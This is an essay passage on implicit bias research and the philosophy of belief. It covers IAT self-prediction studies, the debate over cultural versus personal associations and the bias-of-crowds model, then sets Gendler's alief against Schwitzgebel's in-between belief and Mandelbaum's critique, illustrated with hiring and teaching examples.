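People sometimes say that the IAT exposes a hidden true attitude. If so, an accurate score would show what Maya really thinks of Black applicants, and her instruction to the assistant would only be what she likes to tell herself. This view assumes that she is unaware of the attitude until a test reveals it, and that the attitude is her own. Psychologists have tested the first assumption directly. The second is harder to test, because two people could agree about everything in Maya's mind and still disagree about what makes any of it hers.

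### What "implicit" means

The word "implicit" can easily be taken to mean "unconscious." Corneille and Hütter (2020), in *Implicit?*, reviewed two decades of attitude research and found three main senses of the word: that the attitude was measured indirectly, that the response is automatic, or that the attitude consists of learned associations. Some researchers use hybrid senses, in which "implicit" means both indirect and automatic, or means that a gut feeling drives the response.

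None of these definitions implies that Maya is unaware of the attitude. People notice their own flinches, even though flinches are automatic, and an indirect test can detect a liking that the person would happily have admitted. Direct questions can also detect effects that people don't notice. For example, people tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. Psychologists often treat this effect as a hallmark of implicit cognition, but they usually demonstrate it by asking people what they like.

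Greenwald and Banaji now use "implicit" only for indirect measurement, though they admitted in 2017 that they sometimes lapse. Corneille and Hütter give an example from a 2019 review. In its abstract, Greenwald and a co-author present it as established that people's behavior is guided by attitudes they may be unaware of, but in the closing pages they warn that nobody has established the "unconscious" interpretation. Corneille and Hütter would rather drop the word "implicit", but researchers who study awareness have mostly kept it.

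Awareness also comes in several kinds. In *Implicit Attitudes and Awareness*, Berger uses a distinction that Bertram Gawronski and two colleagues drew in 2006. Suppose Maya feels slightly uneasy when she opens certain files. She has content awareness if she knows that she has this reaction, source awareness if she knows where it came from, and impact awareness if she knows that it lowers some applicants' scores by half a point. Gawronski and his colleagues proposed that implicit attitudes differ from explicit ones because people lack impact awareness of them. But the philosopher Jules Holroyd pointed out that people also miss many effects of their explicit attitudes. Berger adds that he could not list everything that his belief that 2 + 2 = 4 causes him to do.

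Impact awareness matters most for the applicants, because Maya can correct for an influence only if she knows about it or checks for it. But the claim that tests reveal a hidden attitude is about content awareness.

### Predicting one's own scores

In 2014 Adam Hahn and three colleagues tested content awareness by asking people to predict their IAT results. The five tests compared Black, Latino and Asian people with white people, celebrities with ordinary people, and children with adults. As Goedderz and Hahn (2024) describe the procedure in *Awareness and Calibration*, the experimenter first explains that a spontaneous reaction can differ from a considered attitude. Before taking the tests, participants look at the pictures from each one and predict, on a seven-point scale, which group they will react to more positively and by how much. The median correlation between a person's five predictions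 and their five scores was .65. Random guessing would give an average correlation of about zero.

These correlations are within-person, so they compare each of Maya's predictions only with her other predictions. Suppose she scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on three tests, and a colleague scores 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Both women predict no preference on the first test, a slight one on the second and a moderate one on the third. Each has predicted the pattern of her own scores perfectly, but their identical predictions don't show that the colleague's scores are higher. Goedderz and Hahn call predicting the pattern of one's own scores "awareness" and predicting how those scores compare with other people's "calibration", which both women lack.

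Hahn's participants resembled these two women. They ranked their own reactions well, but nearly all of them described their biases as mild, and milder than other people's. This helps explain why people who can predict their results are still often surprised by them, a puzzle Goedderz (2023) takes up in a dissertation. Someone who expects a slight preference will be surprised by the word "strong", even if she knew which of the five tests would show her strongest bias. She could not have known through introspection where a website's designers had set the cut-off for "strong".

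The finding has held up in repeated tests. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) pooled 17 exact replications from Canada, the United States and Germany, and people predicted the pattern of their own scores accurately in every one. The average within-person correlation, after a statistical correction, was .56. It was higher in laboratories (.61) than online (.37), and higher among students (.60) than among the general public (.36). The figure for the general public is the most relevant to a hiring manager. At that level, predictions account for about 13 percent of the variation among a person's own scores. Hahn ran or closely supervised all 17 studies, so replications by a skeptical team would be useful. *Further Evidence for Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2025) extends the finding to other indirect measures and other ways of asking for predictions.

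People could also make good predictions without looking inward. Anyone who follows the news might guess that most people's reactions favor white people, celebrities and children, and predict the same of themselves. To check for this, Hahn and his colleagues compared each person's predictions with those of another participant chosen at random, and found that people's own predictions matched their own scores better. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, found the same for five tests of gender stereotypes, although shared knowledge explained part of the pattern.

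Goedderz and Hahn then studied attitudes to baked goods, where culture gives less guidance and tastes vary more. They had 105 people at the University of Cologne predict their results on IATs that compared plain bread with rolls, croissants, crispbread, cake and sweet pastry, and then take the tests. If people were only repeating what their culture prefers, these participants should have predicted less accurately than the 359 people who had taken the social-group tests in German in the same laboratory, but they did about equally well. They were also better calibrated, because they were willing to call their reactions "moderate" or "strong", whereas people tended to call similar reactions to social groups "mild".

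That is good evidence against a purely cultural explanation, but participants may have based their predictions on their own ratings of how much they liked each item, which they had given just before. A student who has just written that she loves cake can predict her cake score from that, without any access to her automatic reactions. Tom could do the same with sweets, since he has never denied that he likes them.

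### Introspection or inference

Someone who wants to know whether his neighbor is home can look at her window, or look at the clock and go by her usual schedule. Both methods give the right answer on ordinary days, so we can't tell from his accuracy which one he used. To find out, we have to ask him whether she is home on a day when she isn't following that schedule.

Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2026), in *Unconscious mental content in implicit evaluation*, tested whether people have direct access to their implicit evaluations. In eight experiments with 6,794 people, they introduced unfamiliar targets, so that participants had no background knowledge to draw on. They then pushed participants' implicit and explicit evaluations of these targets in opposite directions and asked them to predict their implicit evaluations. Someone with direct access to the implicit evaluation should predict its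 direction correctly, whereas someone who infers it from her explicit opinion should get it wrong.

Participants mostly mispredicted their implicit evaluations. An earlier version of the paper, *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined*, reports that predictions shifted by 0.37 standardized units, in the same direction as explicit evaluations (0.59), not implicit ones (0.22). Individual predictions were still related to individual implicit evaluations, with a coefficient of .30, but this came almost entirely from people whose implicit and explicit evaluations agreed. The coefficient was .35 among these people and .06 among those whose evaluations conflicted.

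In *The Explicit Anchor*, Nudler, Morris and Kurdi propose that people predict their implicit evaluations by starting from their explicit ones and adjusting for whatever else they know, such as what their culture thinks of the group. Their three experiments, with 3,182 people, used made-up words to remove most of that other knowledge. When explicit and implicit evaluations conflicted, the accuracy of people's predictions fell below chance. People with no information would have scored at chance, so these participants must have been relying on a misleading cue.

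The two research programs conflict less than they seem to. Hahn's design shows that people have information that tracks their scores on familiar subjects, but it cannot show where they got it. Kurdi's design can identify the source when people judge something new, though it may not reveal what they can do with reactions they have had for decades. Participants in Kurdi's experiments had acquired their implicit evaluations during the study itself, and these had moved less than their explicit ones, so the participants may have had little to feel. Maya, by contrast, has been reacting to faces all her life. Kurdi and his colleagues treat unconscious mental content as one of several possible interpretations of their results.

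Some evidence also suggests that people do more than copy their explicit opinions when they predict their IAT scores. In the pooled replications of Goedderz and colleagues, explicit ratings had no remaining positive relation to IAT scores once predictions were taken into account. But this is consistent with the anchoring theory, which allows people to adjust their opinions in light of other knowledge. A better test would compare the predictions of people whose reactions to a familiar group have long conflicted with their view of it with the predictions of people who have no such conflict.

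*A Patchier Picture Still* says that observing one's own behavior may not be enough to predict a score, since nobody can observe what she has not yet done, but that it is premature to conclude that people know their implicit attitudes as they know their beliefs. After all, Maya can remember how she reacted last week and infer how she will react tomorrow, just as her husband could. Berger asks instead how the awareness seems to the person who has it. He is aware that he believes his father lives on Main Street without seeming to infer it, whereas he might accept that he blames his father for all his problems only because a psychiatrist says so. Berger thinks an attitude is implicit if the person is either unaware of it or aware of it only in the way the psychiatrist's patient is. By this standard, someone who infers her reaction so quickly that she doesn't notice the inference is aware of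 it in the same way that Berger is aware of his belief about Main Street. Kurdi's experiments investigate how people actually become aware of their attitudes, so they do not settle whether Berger is right about how that awareness seems.

Maya could probably guess that a race IAT would show she has some preference for white faces. But she would be guessing at least partly from evidence that other people could also use, so she has less special authority about this than about what she thinks is fair. A wrong guess would not make her insincere, or make the reaction a truer guide to her values than her avowal, because people are unaware of many things about themselves that have nothing to do with what they value.

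### Knowing a stereotype and holding one

Hal Arkes and Philip Tetlock objected in 2004 that an IAT score may reflect stereotypes that a person knows but does not endorse. Someone who grew up in the United States has seen many negative portrayals of Black people, and may link "Black" with "bad" in memory even if she thinks the portrayals are false and hates them. Patricia Devine had proposed a similar view in 1989, roughly that automatic racial responses show knowledge of a shared stereotype, while self-reports show the personal attitude.

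Replying to their critics in *The Implicit Prejudice Exchange*, Tetlock and Arkes (2004) complain that a person need not endorse anything to count as implicitly prejudiced. They argue that moving from a response time of 3,260 milliseconds to the judgment that someone deserves censure for racism requires a moral assumption, and they see no reason to defer to psychologists about it. They would change their minds if IAT scores were strongly associated with prejudice as the psychologist Gordon Allport defined it in the 1950s, a rigid antipathy based on error, or if the scores predicted unequal treatment of equally qualified people in jobs, housing or school admissions. They proposed that the two camps agree on such tests in advance. Axt and colleagues published a joint study 22 years later that used tests agreed in advance, but these were laboratory tasks, so the second condition remains largely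 untested.

Banaji, Nosek and Greenwald, in *No Place for Nostalgia in Science*, answer that the demand for endorsement misunderstands what an implicit attitude is. Endorsing something means approving of it openly, and they write that talk of endorsing an implicit attitude makes as little sense as talk of "a dog endorsing a bone". They compare attitudes to memory, since psychologists don't regard conscious recall as the only genuine kind of memory. They also reply to the suggestion that the IAT measures "mere" associations, arguing that associations that predict discrimination are worth taking seriously.

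Their argument from prediction is weaker now than it was in 2004, because later data have not confirmed the IAT's early advantage over self-reports in predicting behavior between racial groups. Their point about endorsement still seems right, but it doesn't support the idea of a hidden true attitude. If an implicit attitude doesn't involve endorsement, Maya's score cannot show that she secretly approves of treating Black applicants worse. Banaji and colleagues more or less say this. They decline to call automatic attitudes the genuine ones, and they quote advice from their own website that many people who show an automatic preference for white people are not prejudiced, if prejudice means endorsing negative attitudes or discrimination.

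The dispute over cultural knowledge is partly empirical. In *The associations in our heads belong to us*, Nosek and Hansen investigated it in seven studies with 107,709 participants. Participants reported how warmly they felt toward two groups or things, and then how warmly they thought the average person or society felt. The topics included race, peanuts and shellfish, and the 2004 presidential candidates. If the IAT reflects cultural knowledge, among people with the same explicit attitude, those who think society is more pro-white should have more pro-white IAT scores.

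Scores on the implicit test were related to people's beliefs about their culture, but explicit attitudes accounted for the relation. People also disagreed widely about what their culture thinks. In one set of answers about race, preferences were scored as differences in warmth, from −8 to 8. Estimates of society's preference had a standard deviation of 2.14, compared with 1.89 for people's own preferences. The test could therefore hardly have been measuring a single body of shared knowledge.

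These studies are strong evidence against the idea that an IAT score measures what people would say about their culture. They are weaker evidence against the worry behind the objection. A film may leave an association in Maya's memory without her forming any opinion about society's attitudes, and then her answers about society would not reveal it. Nosek and Hansen themselves conclude that people lack introspective access to the associations they form by living in a culture.

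Russell Fazio and his colleagues made a different argument in 1995. They said that a shared stereotype should produce much the same reaction in everyone, but people's reactions differ, and the differences predict behavior. However, most of the variation in IAT scores may be noise, and Sripada suspects the underlying association is nearly uniform among white Americans. If he is right, the scores look roughly as they would if people had absorbed the association from a common culture.

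### The jingle test

Nosek and Hansen think an association belongs to a person, wherever it came from, if it is present in her mind and influences what she thinks, feels and does. On their view, when she calls it "not mine" she is regulating herself, which people do routinely when they answer questions but not when they respond automatically.

Suppose Tom cannot forget the jingle for a brand of biscuit. It came from an advertising agency, he finds it stupid, and he has never believed its claim that the biscuits are the best in the country. But he hums it in the shower, and it irritates him. It is in his mind and affects what he feels and does, so by Nosek and Hansen's criterion it is his.

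In one sense that is correct. The jingle is in Tom's memory, and if his humming annoys his wife, he is the one who has to deal with it. But he does not thereby hold the opinion that the jingle expresses. The criterion identifies whose mind contains an association and who has to deal with its effects, but this is not enough to identify what a person values.

A defender could reply that a tune is the wrong kind of example, because it contains no liking or disliking. Suppose, then, that years of hearing the jingle have given Tom a slight warmth toward the brand, and he now picks it off the shelf without thinking. It would be odd to say that this positive reaction belongs to the advertising agency rather than to him. Even so, he may feel no loyalty to the brand, have no regret if it disappears, and never count the warmth as a reason to buy it. His reaction would then meet almost none of Scheffler's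 conditions for valuing. For this sort of reason, theories of the deep self, the attitudes that make an action express who the agent is, generally require more than that an attitude be present and influence behavior.

The criterion is also hard to apply to the IAT, because it requires the association to have an influence, and indirect measures added very little to the prediction of discrimination in the study by Axt and colleagues. However, an association that nearly everyone shares could affect everyone's conduct and still explain few of the differences between people. Someone who says that Maya's association is hers because of what it does still needs evidence, beyond her IAT score, that it has an effect.

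### Persons and situations

In *The Bias of Crowds* (2017), Keith Payne and two colleagues suggested that psychologists had been wrong to look for implicit bias mainly in individuals. They describe implicit tests as measures of "situations more than persons". On their model, a score reflects which ideas come easily to mind at the moment, which depends on the person's surroundings as well as the person. The model is named after the wisdom of crowds, in which the average of many poor guesses comes close to the truth. Similarly, averaging many people's scores cancels out most of the individual fluctuation and leaves what their surroundings have in common.

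Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021), in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, draw their main evidence from an experiment on 18 university campuses that tried nine ways of reducing bias. Students' scores on the first and second tests correlated at only .25, whereas campus averages correlated at .72. To illustrate how this could happen, they describe a Confederate monument that some students pass on their way to class. Seeing it might activate anti-Black associations every day, but only in people who walk that way. In other work, they found that American counties that depended more on slavery in 1860 have higher average bias today.

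Connor and Evers (2020), in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, replied that ordinary measurement error explains all this. Implicit bias could be a trait of individuals that the tests measure badly, and averages look stable because the errors cancel out. A short calculation shows how much the campus figures leave open. Suppose a student's score has one part that everyone on her campus shares, a second part that is lastingly her own, and a remainder that is noise. Let c be the campus part's share of the variance. The two lasting parts together must make up 0.25, the individual retest correlation. If 100 students on each campus take the test twice, averaging leaves the campus part intact and divides the variance of the rest by 100. The correlation between campus averages is then

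r = (c + (0.25 − c)/100) / (c + (1 − c)/100).

If the campus accounts for none of the variation in individual scores (c = 0), the stability of campus averages (r) is 0.25, so averaging alone does not make scores more stable. Payne and colleagues found the same result when they had a computer shuffle students randomly between campuses, so the campuses really do differ. But r reaches 0.72 when c is only about 0.017, so a campus average can be very stable even if the campus accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in individual scores.

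Payne and his colleagues accept that scores vary more between individuals than between campuses. They claim only that the variation between campuses is more systematic, and they say that Connor and Evers have restated their own model. This does not explain why the campuses differ. Passing a monument every day could raise a student's score, but students with certain attitudes might also choose certain universities, and researchers cannot use an average to tell these explanations apart. The test–retest data from Elder and colleagues do not help either, because most participants took the test online in places the researchers knew nothing about. Researchers would learn more by testing the same people before and after they move.

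Even if situations explain most of Maya's reaction, the reaction may still be hers. Payne and colleagues point out that fear varies with both the person and the film, and that it makes sense to call a film scary. It makes equal sense to say that the viewer is afraid. But the more the situation explains Maya's reaction, the less the reaction reveals about her in particular. If she scored 0.5 in her present office and would score 0.2 in another, her employer would learn more by examining the office than by examining her.

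### Treating a reaction as one's own

People also form views about which of their reactions are theirs, and these views can affect the attitudes they report. In *Who owns implicit attitudes?*, Cooley, Payne and colleagues (2015) led some participants to regard their automatic reactions to gay men as their own, and others to regard them as unrelated to themselves. Those who took ownership of their reactions then reported attitudes that matched those reactions more closely. *Intentionality of implicit attitudes* (Phillips and Cooley, 2012), an earlier student project in the same laboratory, explains why one might expect this. It starts from the psychologist Daniel Wegner's idea that people work out only afterward whether they caused what they did. If so, an outside suggestion can affect whether a reaction seems intended, and through that what people say they think.

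Asking people to predict their scores has a similar effect. In six studies reported in *Facing one's implicit biases*, Hahn and Gawronski had participants predict their reactions to pictures of minority groups. Afterward, the participants' stated preferences were more biased and closer to their implicit ones, and they were more willing to acknowledge being racially biased. Hahn and Gawronski think the participants were acknowledging biases they already had. That may well be right, since nobody told these participants what to find. But Cooley's participants changed their reports because of a suggestion about whether their reactions were their own, so when people's reports move closer to their reactions, it doesn't always mean they have discovered what they thought all along. If a trainer tells Maya that her score shows who she really is, and she later reports cooler feelings toward Black applicants,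 the trainer may have helped to produce the attitude he believes he uncovered.

Maya can also acknowledge the reaction without adopting it, by admitting "I react this way" while rejecting "this is what I think." But if she disowns the reaction altogether, deciding that it comes from the culture and has nothing to do with her, she may see no reason to review her ratings, and the applicants would still have the lower scores.

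## What someone believes when words and reactions conflict

When Maya says of her reaction to Black applicants "this is not what I think", she assumes that what she thinks is whatever she would say after considering the matter. Philosophers disagree about that assumption. They mostly discuss it using beliefs about matters of fact, where the conflict is sharpest because a person's words and reactions can't both be right.

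Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, imagines Juliet, a white American philosophy professor. She has studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for equality compelling and defends it sincerely. Yet on the first day of term, the Black students in her class never look bright to her. She is more surprised when one of them makes a good comment than when other students do, and her bias affects her grading. On a hiring committee, she needs more evidence to accept that a Black applicant is clever than she needs for other applicants. She may know she is biased and try to correct it, but she can't be vigilant all the time, and her efforts sometimes turn into condescension.

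It is hard to say whether Juliet believes that the races are equally intelligent, because people use several criteria for belief at once. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Belief* groups these criteria by what causes people to acquire or revise a belief, what the belief causes them to do, and how it interacts with their other mental states. Juliet formed her view by looking at evidence, and she reasons from it in arguments, but much of what she does would make more sense if she believed the opposite.

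Schwitzgebel distinguishes five answers:

- She believes in equality, and something other than belief produces her reactions (Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler).
- She believes that Black people are less intelligent, even though she judges that they are not (David Hunter).
- She shifts between the two beliefs as her situation changes (Darrell Rowbottom).
- She believes both (Brie Gertler, as Schwitzgebel reads her).
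- She is in between, so that it is not quite right to say either that she believes in equality or that she doesn't (Schwitzgebel himself).

Eric Schwitzgebel gives the example of Juliet, who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent but whose spontaneous reactions are racially biased. None of the other philosophers he considers discussed exactly this case, so he had to extend their views to it. Whether anyone should call Juliet a racist is a separate question from what she believes.

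### What an alief is

The Grand Canyon Skywalk is a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, about 4,000 feet above the floor. Visitors who step onto it believe it will hold them, or they would stay off. But some are terrified. A reporter saw one woman clutching the side with one hand and a guard's arm with the other. In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2007) says that such visitors believe the walkway is safe and at the same time *alieve* something like "really high up, not safe, get off".

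A typical alief, as she defines it, is a mental state that combines by association a representation of something, a feeling, and a readiness to act. On the Skywalk these are the sight of a cliff edge, fear, and muscles tensing to retreat. Something in a person's surroundings or thoughts sets off all three together, whether or not the person notices. The readiness makes retreat more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Someone sitting at home also has the alief, in the sense that seeing the drop would set it off. Gendler's companion paper, *Alief in Action (and Reaction)* (2008), defines alief more briefly as an innate or habitual propensity to respond to an apparent stimulus in a particular way.

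More familiar explanations don't fit the frightened visitor's hesitation. She isn't trying to fool anyone, including herself. She doesn't doubt that the glass will hold, since she doesn't think she was lucky once she gets across. And if she had forgotten that it is solid, she would do something more dramatic than hesitate.

Gendler's other main examples come from Paul Rozin, a psychologist who studies disgust. He and his colleagues had people eat a square of good chocolate fudge, then offered them two more pieces of the same fudge, one shaped like a disc and the other like dog feces. People knew that the two pieces differed only in shape, but they were strikingly reluctant to eat the one shaped like feces. According to Gendler, they believed it was fudge but alieved something like "feces, disgusting, don't eat".

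Gendler argues that these people weren't just imagining feces, citing another of Rozin's experiments. An experimenter poured sugar from one container into two bottles and asked people to label one as table sugar and the other "not sodium cyanide, not poison". The experimenter then put a little sugar from each bottle into a separate cup of Kool-Aid. People were less willing to drink from the cup with sugar from the second bottle. They didn't believe that the bottle contained cyanide, and the label had prompted them to imagine that it didn't. Gendler concludes that the word "cyanide" set off the reaction regardless of the "not". Unlike alief, believing and imagining both involve accepting something as true, at least within the imagined scene.

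Gendler also relied on experiments by the psychologist John Bargh, in which people who had just unscrambled sentences containing words such as "wrinkle" and "bingo" walked more slowly to the elevator. She thought this kind of effect was beyond reasonable doubt. Other laboratories later failed to reproduce the slow walking, so examples like the Skywalk and the fudge now support her view better.

### Evidence and habit

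Gendler counts the reflective view as the person's belief. A belief is supposed to track the truth, so it is subject to immediate revision when a person's overall evidence changes. If a guard shouted that the glass had cracked, the visitor would at once stop believing that it was safe. Her trembling comes from an alief, which changes through habit, so it doesn't respond to assurances but may fade if she crosses every day. By this standard Juliet believes in equality, because she reached that view by weighing evidence and would presumably give it up if the evidence reversed. Her surprise at clever Black students persists despite plenty of evidence against it.

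Gendler had already considered whether her examples might be cases of in-between believing, an idea Schwitzgebel introduced in 2001 for cases such as gradual forgetting, failure to think something through, and attitudes that vary with mood. She denies that her examples are like these. The visitor says that the walkway is safe, would bet on it, draws conclusions from it, mostly acts on it, and stays equally sure of it throughout.

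Gendler also contrasts her cases with what the philosopher H. H. Price called half-belief. Price's example is a man who avoids walking under ladders but goes under one without a qualm when he is about to miss a train. Gendler imagines that her child is in danger at the far end of a glass bridge. She would cross, entirely certain that the bridge would hold, but she would still shudder. Since her reaction, unlike the man's superstition, persists when the stakes are raised, and she was never in doubt, she thinks it must be something other than a weak or partial belief.

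Schwitzgebel agrees with her that a man trembling on a glass floor still believes it will support him. His reason, given in a note, is that the mismatch between the man's words and his reactions is narrow and arguably excusable. Juliet's mismatch is broad and includes judgments such as "this applicant isn't very sharp". So the two philosophers disagree mainly about whether Juliet is like the man on the glass floor.

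The signs Gendler uses to identify belief suggest that Juliet doesn't clearly believe the races are equal. Juliet says they are and draws the right general conclusions. But if she had to bet on which of two unfamiliar students, one white and one Black, would get the higher grade, she would probably choose the white student. Some of her overall conduct fits a belief in equality and some doesn't. Gendler could reply that Juliet's bets on individual students also express an alief, an automatic reaction that can conflict with belief. But then betting would no longer be a good way to find out what someone believes.

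### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Schwitzgebel's alternative starts from the idea that believing something means being disposed to act, think and feel in the ways characteristic of people who believe it. No single one of these dispositions is the belief. In an example he takes from Gilbert Ryle, someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin tells people so, objects when they deny it and draws conclusions from it, and also skates warily, shudders and warns other skaters.

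Someone can sometimes hold a belief while lacking a disposition that usually goes with it, if there is an excuse. The skater can believe that the ice is thin and still give no warning because he can't see the others, or because he would enjoy watching them fall in. But excuses must have some limit, since with enough of them one could attribute any belief to anyone. Some people will therefore have only some of the dispositions that go with a belief and no good excuse for lacking the rest. Schwitzgebel compares them to Villia, who is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. The question "Is Villia honest?" has no good one-word answer, and the best reply is to say when she tells the truth.

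Being in between belief and disbelief is different from being unsure. Someone who is 60 percent confident that it will rain can say so, and bet and pack accordingly, without any conflict. Juliet argues like an egalitarian and may be completely confident of racial equality every time she thinks about it, but she grades like someone who isn't egalitarian. A confidence level between 0 and 100 percent would not describe this conflict.

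A short answer can still be useful for a particular purpose. "Yes, she believes in equality" is the right answer for a debate organizer who wants to know which side Juliet will take, but "no" is more accurate for a Black student deciding whether to take her class.

Schwitzgebel also disputes Gendler's contrast between evidence and habit, arguing that habits respond to evidence. Someone who starts parking in a new lot soon heads that way after work, sometimes without further thought. Schwitzgebel thinks that Juliet's bias would eventually weaken if she met enough brilliant Black people. He cites a 2009 study that reported a sharp drop in implicit prejudice among people who had followed Barack Obama's presidential campaign. That is weak support, because Kathleen Schmidt and Brian Nosek found in far more data that implicit racial attitudes barely changed in that period.

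Avowals, on the other hand, often fail to respond to evidence. Juliet's egalitarianism is part of her politics, and Schwitzgebel suspects that many liberals would be very slow to revise it in response to good contrary evidence. Nagel (2011) adds experimental examples in *Gendler on alief*. In a classic study from 1959, people spent an hour on tedious tasks, and the experimenters then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that it had been fun. Those who received $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable, apparently because they needed to justify what they had said. When Gawronski and a colleague ran a similar experiment, low payment moved explicit attitudes away from the evidence but left implicit ones unchanged.

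Nagel also describes a study in which training changed only the automatic attitude. Michael Olson and Russell Fazio showed white Americans a long stream of pictures and words in which Black faces often appeared with positive items. Participants could not say afterward which pairings they had seen, and their answers to questionnaires about race did not change. But they no longer showed the usual bias on a priming test, and the effect was still there two days later. This shows that automatic reactions can change quickly with experience. The change may not have been a response to evidence, though, because pairings arranged by an experimenter give no information about what Black people are like.

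Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, asks how sensitive to evidence a state must be to count as a belief. If beliefs had to respond to evidence immediately, a student who accepts that some infinities are larger than others only after reading a proof several times would not count as believing it. If they had to respond uniformly, a teenager who listens to his friends about the job market but ignores the same advice from his parents would have opinions about it that don't count as beliefs. If responding to some evidence is enough, many reactions count, including that of a baseball fielder who can't say where the ball will land but uses what he sees to run to the right place.

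Gendler can reply that beliefs *ought* to change with the evidence, so a stubborn liberal who ignores it is violating a norm and isn't a counterexample. This defense seems good for the Skywalk, where nobody would call the trembling visitor unreasonable. It works less well for Juliet. A colleague might well ask her, "You've taught dozens of excellent Black students, so why are you still surprised?" The colleague would be assuming that her surprise should have changed with the evidence too. Gendler herself thinks something is amiss when alief and belief conflict, so the norm doesn't clearly separate Juliet's judgment from her reactions. It would count further against Gendler if reactions like Juliet's changed promptly when people learned relevant facts, such as that a student had won a national prize.

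Zimmerman also sides with judgment, but for a different reason, which is how we treat people. Suppose Ben reads in an email that his usual bridge is closed for a month and, the next morning, drives toward it anyway. We wouldn't call him ignorant or try to persuade him with arguments, as we would if he believed the bridge was open. Schwitzgebel accepts this but points out that we would remind Ben of the email, and that Ben might curse himself for stupidly thinking the bridge was open, so our reactions to him are divided, as he is.

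### The opposite belief, and a belief that shifts

Hunter thinks people can have beliefs they reject as false, much as smokers can want cigarettes and wish they didn't. On his view, Juliet could believe that Black people are less intelligent and be alienated from that belief. Schwitzgebel says that if he had to choose between the two simple answers, he would lean toward saying she has the belief, since her students encounter her daily behavior far more often than her considered opinions.

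But hardly anyone says "I believe that Black people are less intelligent, and that belief is false". Schwitzgebel thinks this reflects the nature of belief. By rejecting the claim, Juliet already lacks an important part of believing it, so an alienated belief would always be an in-between one. Hunter's answer also becomes less plausible the more Juliet's avowed view affects what she does. It does have some effect, as blatant racism shocks her and she sometimes tries to correct her own bias.

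The evidence about real people also counts against treating avowals as mere talk. In the joint study by Axt and colleagues, what people said about race predicted how they treated others much better than their scores on indirect measures did. Schwitzgebel invented Juliet, so he can stipulate that her words are a poor guide to her conduct. The finding suggests that people as divided as she is may be less common than one would expect from the attention philosophers give her.

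Rowbottom suggests that when someone's words and reactions conflict, their degree of belief is highly sensitive to context. Juliet would be confident that the races are equally intelligent at a debate and much less confident in front of a new class. This works quite well for Ben, who seems to lose track of the closure and then recover it. It works badly when Juliet's egalitarian view and her biased reactions are active at once. For example, she could agree with the conclusion of a Black student's essay on racial equality and still undervalue the essay when she grades it. It is also unclear, on this account, what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about neither race nor intelligence, although people don't normally lose their beliefs when they stop thinking about them.

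### Two beliefs stored separately

Whether Juliet could believe both things depends partly on what a belief is. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, describes representationalism, probably the dominant view in recent philosophy. On this view, to believe something is to have a representation of it stored in the mind and available for reasoning. A mind could store two contradictory representations, and Juliet might use one when she debates and the other when she looks around a classroom.

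Eric Mandelbaum, who defends this view, thinks it makes alief unnecessary. In *Against Alief* (2013), he presents Gendler with a dilemma about the content of an alief. If the content is a proposition, such as "that bottle contains cyanide", it can be true or false and can serve as a premise. But then alief looks like ordinary belief, since beliefs can also be unconscious and come with feelings and impulses. If the content is only a string of associated ideas, such as "cyanide, dangerous, avoid", Mandelbaum argues that alief can't explain what people do.

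His first reason is that people avoid one bottle and its contents. If "cyanide", "dangerous" and "avoid" merely came to mind in succession, they would have no more reason to avoid the bottle than the window or the experimenter's forehead. To connect the danger with the bottle, they must think something with the structure of a sentence. This argument may prove too much, because a rat that has become sick after eating a certain food avoids that food and not the rest of its cage. So either rats have sentence-like thoughts too, or perception can direct a reaction at an object without such thoughts.

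Mandelbaum's second reason is that people seem to draw inferences from the states that Gendler calls aliefs. Fans will pay a lot for clothing that a celebrity has worn, but much less if someone has washed it since. They would deny that the celebrity left a special essence in the fabric, yet they act as if they had reasoned that the essence was there and that washing removes it. A string of associations can't take part in reasoning. But according to Gendler, people also hesitate to wear a freshly laundered shirt that belonged to someone they dislike. If they were reasoning from a belief about something that washes off, laundering should have made the shirt acceptable.

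Juliet's need for extra evidence also resembles reasoning. Suppose she assumes, without realizing it, that one in four white applicants is outstanding but only one in seven Black applicants, which gives odds of 1:3 and 1:6. She then reads a writing sample of a quality that outstanding applicants are four times as likely as others to produce. Multiplying by four gives odds of 4:3 for a white applicant and 4:6 for a Black one, so she judges only the white applicant outstanding. A second sample of the same quality raises the Black applicant's odds to 16:6, and she judges that applicant outstanding too. A hidden belief that she uses as a starting assumption should matter less as evidence builds up, but an association that makes each new sample seem a little worse could go on mattering indefinitely. An experiment that varied the amount of evidence could therefore help distinguish Mandelbaum's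 explanation from Gendler's.

Mandelbaum also says he would change his mind if there were a case in which someone's beliefs changed because of the evidence alone while an alief with the same kind of content persisted. Such a case is hard to find because ordinary beliefs can also persist despite contrary evidence. For example, members of doomsday cults have become more confident after the predicted day passed.

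Schwitzgebel doubts that it is informative to say Juliet "believes both." He argues that nobody can understand the claim until someone explains in which respects she acts like an egalitarian and in which she doesn't, and that the claim adds nothing to that explanation. He accepts that she might have contradictory representations, but thinks having a representation is not enough for believing it. If it were enough, a person who hears that dogs are made of paper would believe it even while rejecting it as absurd, which is what Mandelbaum holds.

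Representationalists object that Schwitzgebel only lists what Juliet does, whereas a stored belief would explain why she does it. He answers that they have little evidence for such a store. Something in an outgoing person's brain also explains her behavior, but it need not be a switch set to "extravert". Future findings could help decide this part of the dispute. The case for a second belief would be strong if psychologists showed that one stored assumption produces Juliet's grading, her surprise and her seating of guests at dinner, and that correcting it changes them all, but weak if each habit had to be changed separately.

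### Does alief explain enough?

Nagel's criticisms are milder than Mandelbaum's, and one of them concerns prediction. People with a phobia of spiders seem to fit Gendler's theory well, since they agree that their fear is irrational and still refuse a treat if a spider has touched the wrapper. One would expect them to have stronger automatic associations between spiders and danger than other people. Peter de Jong and his colleagues tested this with the IAT and another indirect measure, and found no significant difference. They concluded that people without the phobia have the same negative reaction and override it. If so, an alief about spiders can't by itself explain why one person runs from a spider and another catches it in a glass. Gendler can say that everyone shares the alief and some people control it better, but then she needs an account of control, which she has mostly not given.

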